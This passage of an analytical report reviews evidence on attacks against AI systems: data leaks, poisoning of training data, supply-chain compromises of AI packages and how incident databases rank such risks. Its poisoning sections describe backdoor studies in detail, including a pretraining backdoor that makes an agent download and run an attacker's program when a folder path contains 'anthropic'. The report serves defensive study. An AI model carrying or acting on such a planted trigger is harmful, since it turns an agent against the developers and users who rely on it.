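Known leaks of private data from AI services have had simpler causes. In March 2023, without any attack on the model, a fault in a software library that ChatGPT used showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the same fault might have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

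In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of records, including users' chat histories and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it, but it is unknown whether anyone else had found it first. Anyone who had could have read private conversations in full, which no published inference attack on a language model allows.

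Employees can also give the data away themselves. According to Korean press reports, Samsung staff pasted confidential source code and the transcript of an internal meeting into ChatGPT within weeks of getting permission to use it in 2023. Samsung then restricted the use of such tools. No one has shown that the code reached a competitor, but Samsung had lost control over where it was stored.

Grosse and Ebert recruited 3,270 adults for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). The sample was representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and 35.7% used a chatbot at least once a week. The main survey, in June and July 2024, covered 906 of these regular users, 601 of whom used chatbots at work. About half said they removed sensitive details before submitting text. Most said they did not share sensitive data, but a few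 admitted to sharing passwords or similarly sensitive information. Most did not know that the provider might train on their conversations or that they could opt out.

These figures are self-reported, and some people would be reluctant to admit breaking their employer's rules, so the true figures are probably worse. Even a low rate can produce many leaks at a large firm. If 1% of a firm's 10,000 chatbot users each pasted in one confidential document a year, the firm would have 100 leaks a year, whereas an inference attack requires a skilled attacker who has chosen to target that firm.

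The fear of losing private data was therefore well founded, although there is much better evidence of exposure than of resulting damage. In the cases above, data escaped through faulty software, an unprotected database and information typed in by staff. Executives who worried about leaks after 2024 were roughly right about how data gets out. The organizations that picked membership inference or model inversion in 2020 may well have had the same worry, since their list did not include plain leaks. One bank told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it wanted to protect the client and employee information in its models but had no plan for doing so. It could have cut most of its risk with access controls and rules about what staff may upload.

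If a provider trains on its customers' conversations, its model could memorize a document that an employee pasted in, and a stranger could later extract it. Researchers have shown each step separately, but there is no public case of the whole sequence. Such a leak would be hard to notice, because the stranger's queries could look like any other customer's, and the company might never learn that its document had been in the training data.

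## Whether poisoned data, third-party components and ordinary intrusions did harm

In the 2020 Microsoft interviews, more organizations picked poisoning than any other attack, and none picked supply chain attacks. Researchers have since shown that an attacker may need surprisingly few documents to poison a language model, but hardly any victims are known. Meanwhile, attackers have repeatedly tampered with software that AI developers install, and have broken into AI systems through unprotected servers and with stolen passwords.

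### How much data an attacker needs

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training set. For a large language model, even a tiny share is a lot of text. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which means 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For DeepSeek's V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the same share would be almost nine million such documents.

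The largest models are the hardest to poison if attackers need a fixed share of the training data, but they may be the easiest if attackers need a fixed number of documents. A bigger collection of web text has more places to hide the same few hundred documents.

### Buying expired web addresses

An attacker also has to get the poisoned data into the training set, which most earlier papers assumed was possible. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a cheap way to do it. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because the images would take too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user therefore downloads the images separately. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses.

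The researchers checked ten datasets for expired domains that were for sale. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in any of them for $1,000, or at least 0.01% for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired, but even a dataset released during the study was vulnerable on its first day because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

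An attack like this only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker has bought the domains. To count them, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and recorded requests for the images. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled and sent at least half its requests for that dataset's images. Even with this strict test, they found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered every request with an error message instead of an image.

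They then used their own computers to simulate an attack, replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's images (0.00025%) and training a model on the result. The simulated attacker couldn't change the captions, so the researchers chose images whose captions already suited their purpose. The model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a separate test, the attack made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

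Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can work out when the program will reach an article and edit the article just beforehand. The false text stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer corrects the page.

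After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted checks that let users confirm that a downloaded file matches the original. These checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized photograph. Three large datasets published later still lacked the checks.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In one dataset they found a single such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains where an image had changed.

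### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

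The researchers measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable each token is given the tokens before it. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

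The researchers found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also found it in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. When they used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the greater amount of clean text.

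Gibberish is a mild harm, and Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers thought this behaviour unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the main stage of training on web text, would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

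### More harmful backdoors need more documents

Researchers addressed some of these gaps in 2026, and their results suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to train a four-billion-parameter model to covertly misuse the software tools an AI agent can call. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no attack worked with fewer than 750, even when those made up almost half the data. The backdoor was also easy to notice when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

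Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through the full training process. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an innocent request from an Anthropic employee.

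The agents in the table all had four billion parameters. Their percentages are the share of prompts that produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned documents or examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | Worked at every size tested |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden misuse of tools | About 1,000 | Usually worked |
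| Hu and colleagues, unusual characters | Running the attacker's program | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, unusual characters | Running the attacker's program | About 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, folder path | Running the attacker's program | About 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts |

The highest figure came from documents that stated the rule in plain prose, such as a fake note about a software update. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent reached only 3.2%. The plain documents would also be harder to filter because they look like ordinary technical writing. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ability tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

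Half a million documents is a lot for an outsider to plant. Hu and colleagues did not test the folder trigger with fewer, and the 1.4% came from a single training run. Their work is good evidence that a dangerous backdoor can survive clean training, but weak evidence that a few thousand documents would be enough.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many planted documents would reach a training set if an attacker posted comments on websites. They simulated the process instead of posting real comments. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had a comment system, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text:

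0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages to poison 250. Most attempts would fail only because the page had no comments, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 comments. But many sites moderate comments or require an account, and nobody can be sure which pages a developer will collect. The comments were also much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, averaging about 38 words, so 250 of them might not be enough.

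Later training also weakened the effect. Graf and colleagues used comments to make models favour one company over a rival, and instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the bias. The smallest models kept about 40% of it and the larger ones less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Clean training may be better at correcting a general preference than a rule about a rare trigger. Neither team tested models nearly as large as commercial ones.

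### Has anyone poisoned a deployed model?

Very few cases of malicious poisoning are publicly documented. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for an Israeli security think tank, lists four prominent "real-world" cases, but only two involved anyone hostile. One of those was Tay, where poisoning caused only part of the bot's behaviour. The other two cases were research. Carlini and colleagues altered no public data in their work on Wikipedia and LAION, and a 2018 study used tampered data to mislead a model that calculated doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

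The remaining case is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites that publishes propaganda on a large scale. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Academic researchers tested four chatbots later that year and found disinformation in only about 5% of answers, which they thought appeared mainly where better sources were scarce. Neither result shows that the network changed a model, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page it never trained on.

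AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum with 46,000 followers whose members plant falsehoods for AI companies to collect. It reports that misinformation groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. AI search summaries normally draw on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so this probably required no change to the model either.

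The clearest known sabotage of a model's training came from an insider. In 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model, and that its commercial models were unaffected. According to press reports, the intern tampered with code, not data. Like the resentful data labellers in the 2022 practitioner survey, the intern had legitimate access.

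There are no good figures for how often poisoning happens. *Data poisoning*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, reports that none of the surveys it checked gave a figure, though the company would benefit from an alarming one. One explanation is that few attackers try it. An attacker who plants documents on the web may wait months for a developer to train on them and never find out whether the attack worked, while a stolen password gives access immediately.

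Another explanation is that successful attacks go unnoticed or unreported. The models that Hu and colleagues poisoned passed ordinary tests, and a developer who found a backdoor would have little reason to announce it. The lack of known victims is therefore decent evidence against frequent, disruptive poisoning, but weak evidence against rare backdoors that nobody has triggered yet.

### How a model file or a package can run hidden code

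A simpler danger for a company that downloads a model is that the file may contain malicious code. Many developers have saved models in a Python format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including one that runs commands. Malicious instructions can therefore run as soon as somebody loads the file, before the model makes any predictions. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

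When a developer installs a package by name from a public index such as PyPI, the main one for Python, the installer also fetches every other package that the first one depends on. Unless the developer has specified an exact version, the installer normally takes the newest. An attacker who can publish one bad version under a trusted name can therefore reach anyone who installs or updates the package that day, including people who only use something that depends on it.

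In December 2022 an attacker used a fake package to target PyTorch, one of the most widely used toolkits for building models. PyTorch's nightly test version needed a package called torchtriton from the maintainers' own index. The attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, and the installer gave PyPI priority. According to the maintainers, people who installed the Linux test version between December 25 and 30 received a program that copied system details, login keys and files from their home folders and sent them to an outside server. The normal version of PyTorch was unaffected. The press reported more than 2,300 downloads of the fake package. Someone who claimed responsibility said it was security research and that they had deleted the data, which outsiders couldn't check.

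Attackers and researchers have also uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models there that could run malicious code. One gave control of the computer that loaded it to someone at a research network's address, so it may have been an experiment. In 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, found two models with malicious code that the site's scanner had missed. Neither company named any victims. Vectra AI reports that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the site's top trending model repository.

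### Packages that attackers took over

Attackers who take over an existing package can reach its users. In December 2024, attackers exploited a weakness in the automated build system of Ultralytics, a popular package for recognizing objects in images, and put a cryptocurrency miner into several releases. In July 2025, somebody altered the code-editor add-on for Amazon's Q coding assistant, inserting an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version before discovering the change, but said that a mistake in the code kept the instruction from running and that no customer lost anything. The add-on had nearly a million installations, so a more careful attacker could have done great damage.

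The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 was more serious. Developers use this package to connect their software to hundreds of language models, so the computers that run it often hold valuable access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes two malicious versions that appeared on PyPI on March 24. They searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them in encrypted form to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. One version was worse because it ran whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM, according to Coopersmith's post to a security mailing list, *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026).

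LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran on their own code. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. They apparently used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM directly, without changing its public source code, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack.

The attack was short, but accounts differ on how long it lasted. The maintainers say the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert to British health services, gives start and end times about three hours apart. The maintainers advise anyone who installed the package within a window of more than five hours to check their systems. According to Trend Micro, a security company, people noticed the attack because a mistake in the malware made it copy itself until the machine crashed. Without that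 mistake, the attack might have gone on much longer.

LiteLLM has not said how many victims there were, so the damage is uncertain. Customers who used its official container, a packaged copy with fixed versions of all its software, were safe. This is good evidence that fixing versions is a cheap defence, since it protects a company from a bad release unless the company chose that release.

Packages can also be dangerous without any tampering. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) examined 854 machine learning code repositories and found that the most frequent flaws were ordinary ones, such as failing to check inputs properly. Its finer details need caution, because a language model extracted much of the information and the paper wrongly describes the language model GPT-2 as a convolutional network, a design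 used mainly for images. The general finding is unsurprising, since machine learning libraries are large pieces of ordinary software.

### Unlocked servers and stolen keys

Some attackers break into AI systems directly. Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many computers, accepts jobs without a password by default because its developers expect users to run it on a private network. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent months breaking into Ray servers that companies had left open to the internet. The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and collected passwords and cloud keys. They could also have altered the models on those servers, but mining offered a quicker profit.

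Stolen credentials let attackers into even well-secured systems. Microsoft sued a group that had used keys stolen from the company's customers to reach AI image generators on its Azure cloud service and sold the access to others, who made harmful pictures. The owner of a stolen key may also have to pay for its unauthorized use.

In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat service for company websites, and used them to copy customer records from other firms' accounts with Salesforce, a widely used sales database. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations. The victims were exposed only because they had connected a supplier's product to their data, so the theft was a supply chain attack as well as an ordinary intrusion.

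### What IBM's breach studies show

Individual cases can't show how common such breaches are. The best-known attempt to measure them is IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The Ponemon Institute does the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsors and analyses the study. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). They came from 16 countries and 17 industries (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026).

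More than 20% of these organizations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, compared with 13% in IBM (2025). Every organization in the sample had suffered a breach, so the figure does not apply to all companies. The rise is probably too large to be chance, but companies had also installed more AI in the meantime, which gave attackers more to target.

The causes were mostly outside the model. In 27% of these cases the attacker came through a compromised application, plug-in or API (a connection that lets programs use a service), and in another 27% through badly configured cloud systems. Each figure represents only about 33 organizations, so neither is precise. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that supply chain compromise was the most common cause of AI incidents in the 2025 study. The 2026 category of compromised applications and plug-ins seems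 to include many of the same kinds of incident. Joos (2026) reports in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* that it made almost no difference whether a company used an open or a proprietary model.

IBM's most quoted figure is the share of organizations with an AI-related breach that lacked proper access controls, the rules about who may use a system. It was 97% in 2025 and 92% in 2026. These figures don't show that missing controls caused nearly all the breaches, because most organizations lacked them anyway. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that only 40% of organizations in the 2026 study used access controls on AI models at all. If controls made no difference, about 60% of AI-related breaches would have happened at organizations without them. The gap between 60% and 92% suggests that controls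 help, though people may also judge their controls more harshly after a breach.

These incidents did real harm, mostly of familiar kinds. Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* reports that in the 2025 study, 60% of AI-related incidents led to data leaks and almost a third disrupted operations. Across breaches of all kinds, a compromised partner or supplier added $227,250 to the average cost, the most of 30 factors IBM studied, according to *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means* by Cycode, a company that sells software supply chain security.

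IBM also found that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, for example to imitate somebody's voice. It calls these breaches "AI-enabled", a term that is easy to confuse with attacks on AI.

### The threat that nobody picked

Of the options that organizations passed over in 2020, the two covering the supply chain have since been best supported by real incidents. LiteLLM's maintainers confirmed that it had been compromised. The attackers were criminals or behaved like them, and their method requires no knowledge of machine learning. Organizations chose poisoning most often, and the laboratory evidence for it is much stronger than it was in 2020, but there is still no confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a commercial model.

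Part of this contrast arises because malicious packages are easier to detect than poisoned models. Investigators can find a malicious package and read its code, but a poisoned model looks like any other. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to the organizations that feared poisoning.

The organizations may also have had a sensible reason for leaving out the supply chain. Stolen cloud keys do the same harm whether they leaked through an AI package or an accounting package, and interviewees who considered packages the IT department's responsibility would not have called them a threat to machine learning. But AI developers install many packages and download models from strangers, often on machines that hold valuable keys, so the same attack can reach more at an AI company than at most others.

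Poisoning can come through the supply chain. The attack that Carlini and colleagues designed works because developers trust a list of web addresses that somebody else compiled, and the documents in the later experiments would reach a model through text its developer did not write. An organization that feared poisoning in 2020 and responded by checking the sources of its data, models and packages would have protected itself against both poisoning and supply chain attacks.

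## What incident records can show about the ranking

A few well-documented cases can show that an attack happens, but they can't show whether it should rank above another. One way to test a ranking is to count the recorded cases of each attack. Two recent studies found that such counts did not closely match the priorities of security specialists and companies. But public records miss some attacks far more often than others, so the mismatch is weak evidence about whether those priorities were right.

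### The OWASP ranking and 6,639 records

OWASP, a non-profit, publishes ranked lists of software security risks for developers. In August 2026 it released a new list for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) announced that hundreds of experts contributed and that the research drew on thousands of real incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the experts' ranking with those incidents. Lambros and Wilson help lead the project that produces the list, but their analysis is not an official OWASP document.

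The ranking came from only about 29 practitioners, who scored 20 candidate risks for importance. Lambros and Wilson took the median rank of each risk.

Lambros and Wilson used 6,639 labelled records for the comparison. Of these, 6,297 came from three public lists of software flaws, and 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI whose entries read like news summaries. They call all of them "incidents". But an entry in a list of software flaws normally means that somebody found a weakness, whether or not anyone used it in an attack, so most of the records are not evidence of attacks.

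Three language models read each record and voted on which of the 20 risks it described, if any. One reviewer then checked samples by hand. The models were right 93% of the time when they labelled a record as prompt injection, but only 13% of the time when they labelled one as a weakness in the numerical versions of documents that models search.

Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts for such errors. In simplified form:

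estimated true count = labelled count × precision / recall

Precision is the share of a category's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of its true cases that the models found. Suppose, hypothetically, that the models label 200 records as one risk, with 50% precision and 25% recall. About 100 of those labels are correct, which is a quarter of the true cases, so the estimated total is 400. The full method also carries the uncertainty in precision and recall through to the final ranks.

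The correction is weakest for the harm database, where nobody had checked precision. Nobody had measured recall there for 16 of the 20 risks either, so Lambros and Wilson assumed it was about 1%. At that recall, one correctly labelled record represents about 100 cases, so a few news stories could move a risk several places in the ranking.

### Weak agreement

Lambros and Wilson measured agreement with Cohen's weighted kappa, which penalizes small differences in rank less than large ones. A kappa of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. They found a kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be moderate or no better than chance.

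Sensitive information disclosure was near the top of both rankings, which fits the concern about data leaks that executives reported in surveys. The table shows the five widest disagreements, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Tampering with an AI agent's stored memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through the interface that connects models to tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
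| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Prompt injection's twelfth place is uncertain, since the data are compatible with any place from fourth to eighteenth. The official list gives a reason for the low count, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but anyone could defend any overrated risk this way, and testing it would take records of the attempts that defenders stopped. Labelling may also explain part of the gap, because each record counted only once, and a case where an injected instruction makes an assistant leak a file could go under either prompt injection or information disclosure.

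Lambros and Wilson think the two risks involving agents are too new to have left many records. They attribute the high count for weaponized models partly to deepfakes in the harm database. But the labeling models put 863 records in that category, and the harm database supplied only 342 records in all. At least 521 therefore came from lists of software flaws, where deepfakes should be rare, so many of those labels are probably wrong.

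More fundamentally, the two rankings measure different things. The practitioners scored importance, which includes how much damage an attack would do, while the records show only how often each risk appeared in them. A rare but disastrous risk should rank high with practitioners and low by incident count, so even a perfect count could not show that the practitioners were wrong.

The comparison also leaves out poisoning and model theft, the two attacks that organizations picked most often in the 2020 Microsoft interviews. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many cases of poisoning their data had missed, so the experts' votes alone determined its rank. The same was true of "unbounded consumption", the risk of letting users query a model without limits, which includes copying a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine. None of the ten risks on the published list is a perturbation attack,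 so the analysis provides almost no evidence on whether organizations underrated those attacks.

### Why the votes counted for three quarters

The final list combines the two rankings, with a weight of 0.75 on the votes and 0.25 on the incident data. Lambros and Wilson give three reasons for giving the votes more weight. The list is meant to express a consensus of practitioners. The incident data are noisy, because they miss some risks more than others and include only what reaches public databases. The data also agree only weakly with the experts.

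The first two reasons are sound, but the third is not, because disagreement between two sources is an equal reason to doubt both. A weight of 0.25 on the data is a reasonable judgement, but the analysis doesn't show that it is better than 0.1 or 0.5.

Lambros and Wilson also call the expert ranking robust because none of four language models labelled a test set better than the method behind the ranking did. Three of the models had already helped label the records, so the test shows little about how different models would rank the incidents. It also provides no evidence that the experts were right. Another weakness is that one reviewer, the project author, decided the correct label for all 1,200 records in the test set and overruled the models on 553 of them. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge this and want a second reviewer.

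### Which flaws companies accept reports about

Companies also show their priorities when they tell outside researchers which flaws they want reported. In the review of 264 AI companies cited earlier, Piao and colleagues found 48 policies that mention AI flaws. The table shows how many of them accept or reject reports of each kind of flaw.

| Flaw | Accept | Reject | Share that accept |
|---|---|---|---|
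| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |

Like the 2020 interviews, this order places model extraction above adversarial examples, but the numbers are too small to support a ranking. Each flaw was rejected by one company. Ten policies mention extraction and five mention adversarial examples, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

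A company may also reject a report because the problem is hard to fix, even if it does not consider the risk low. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible. OpenAI rejected some problems because it could not fix them directly. On model extraction, Google's reason had more to do with risk, since it noted that models often contain sensitive intellectual property.

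Piao and colleagues compared these policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, that involved companies in their sample. They noted that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft paid close attention to adversarial examples and model theft in their policies, although "these subdomains accounted for less than 10% of publicly reported incidents". It is unclear whether the 10% applies to each attack or to both together. The study's categories came from a general classification of AI risks that puts most attacks on AI systems under one heading, so either attack alone may have made up much less than 10%.

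Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. Piao and colleagues see a possible mismatch, but it is between companies' security policies and public harm. A company can reasonably use its security policy for attacks it can fix and deal with offensive output elsewhere.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. In 198, somebody had used AI to harm others, often with deepfakes. Only 19 involved a system that misbehaved because of an adversarial prompt. Harm databases mostly contain cases of harm done with AI, whereas the organizations surveyed since 2020 were ranking attacks on AI systems.

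### How a case reaches a database

An attack appears in a public database only after several things have happened. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six steps:

1. Somebody detects the harm.
2. Somebody recognizes that an AI system was involved.
3. Somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
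5. The database picks up the report.
6. The case fits the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each step multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a deepfake scam has a 90% chance of passing each step and a model extraction has a 50% chance. Then 53% of the scams but only 1.6% of the extractions would reach the database. If the two were equally common, the database would contain about 34 scams for every extraction.

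Incident records are likely to miss extraction and poisoning because these attacks can be hard to notice. A customer who copies a model sends queries that resemble anyone else's, and a poisoned model can pass ordinary tests. Attacks that defenders stop are rarely recorded either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, notes that organizations seldom report the controls that worked and that the counts depend on who publishes. Its largest group of cases came from one independent research site.

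Companies also keep cases to themselves. Li and colleagues point out that firms have little incentive, and often no duty, to publish problems they find in their own systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies listed in filings to the US financial regulator. When a filing left out the risk behind an incident, outsiders could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

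Lists of software flaws have a different bias, toward faults in a particular version of a particular program, which a maintainer can patch. A malicious package or a missing input check fits that format well, but a classifier's weakness to small perturbations does not. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found no widely accepted standard for classifying weaknesses in AI, and AVID, a database created for the purpose, had only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on its public site. So many supply chain attacks are documented partly because the software industry already had a good system for documenting them.

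Mengesha and colleagues expect news-based databases to be biased toward sudden, dramatic cases with English-speaking victims and to miss slow or private harm. A case can also appear several times. The researchers searched the OECD's AI incident monitor, which collects news articles automatically, for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm in the United States in 2025. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general commentary.

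Public attention and wider use can raise the number of reports even if the systems become safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, predicts that underreporting will grow too, because journalists may lose interest in incidents that have become routine. In the self-harm example, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that harmful answers had risen by a factor of about 1.7 while relevant conversations had tripled, so the risk per conversation had fallen by about 40%. They could not establish a trend for cyberattacks with the same method, because attackers do not disclose how many attempts they make and failed attacks go unreported.

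### What it means to find no cases

An empty incident database is stronger evidence that attacks are rare when attacks are more likely to be recorded. If each attack had a 50% chance of reaching the database and five had happened, the chance of finding none would be only 3%, so an empty database would be good evidence that there had been fewer than five. If each attack had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it, almost 3,000 could have happened and there would still be a 5% chance of finding none.

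The lack of known poisoning victims is better evidence against attacks that ruin a popular chatbot, which users would notice, than against backdoors that nobody has triggered. Similarly, a lack of recorded thefts is almost no evidence that small firms aren't copying rivals' pricing models, because the queries used to copy them can look ordinary.

Perturbation attacks fall in between. The result of a successful attack is often visible, such as a fraudulent payment or an infected computer, but the method may not be, as with the phishing pages described earlier. Incident records can therefore show that evasion causes losses, but not how often attackers use gradients.

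An empty record is not evidence that an attack is common, either. The claim that model extraction must be widespread because it is hard to detect has no more evidence behind it than the claim that it never happens. When an attack is hard to detect, people have to judge how common it is from other considerations, such as how much it costs, who would profit and whether the attacker has the necessary access.

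### What better evidence would look like

Mandatory reporting would help with cases that companies know about and keep quiet, but not with attacks they never noticed. The rules that Mengesha and colleagues describe, as of May 2026, were narrow. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. Laws in California and, from 2027, New York apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and do not require public disclosure either. A retailer whose model a competitor had copied would probably not have to report it under any of these laws.

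According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases lack the activity logs and system details needed to work out why an incident happened. Its example is a 2016 chatbot, apparently Tay. One classification attributed the bot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias", a fault in the training data. Others treat the same event as poisoning. With the logs, an investigator could separate remarks that users had told the bot to repeat from those it had learned.

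Logs would also record failed attempts. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends recording near misses, meaning failures caught before they did damage, and obtaining audit data by working directly with organizations that use AI. Aviation has long had a confidential system for reporting near misses, and MITRE is developing a confidential repository for AI incidents, according to Li and colleagues. If companies shared the inputs their detectors blocked, researchers could test whether prompt injection is rare in public records because defences work, and look for signs that an algorithm generated some of the inputs.

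Better surveys would be cheaper than either. A survey could ask each respondent how likely each attack is in the next 12 months and, separately, how much it would cost. Researchers could then compare the likelihood estimates with incident rates and the cost estimates with the losses of known victims. The questions should cover ordinary intrusions as well as attacks on models, and should appear in a random order. The survey should go both to companies that build models and to companies that buy them. It should also ask whether the organization monitors its models for attacks. If an organization doesn't monitor them, researchers should treat its report of no attacks as a missing answer rather than as zero attacks.
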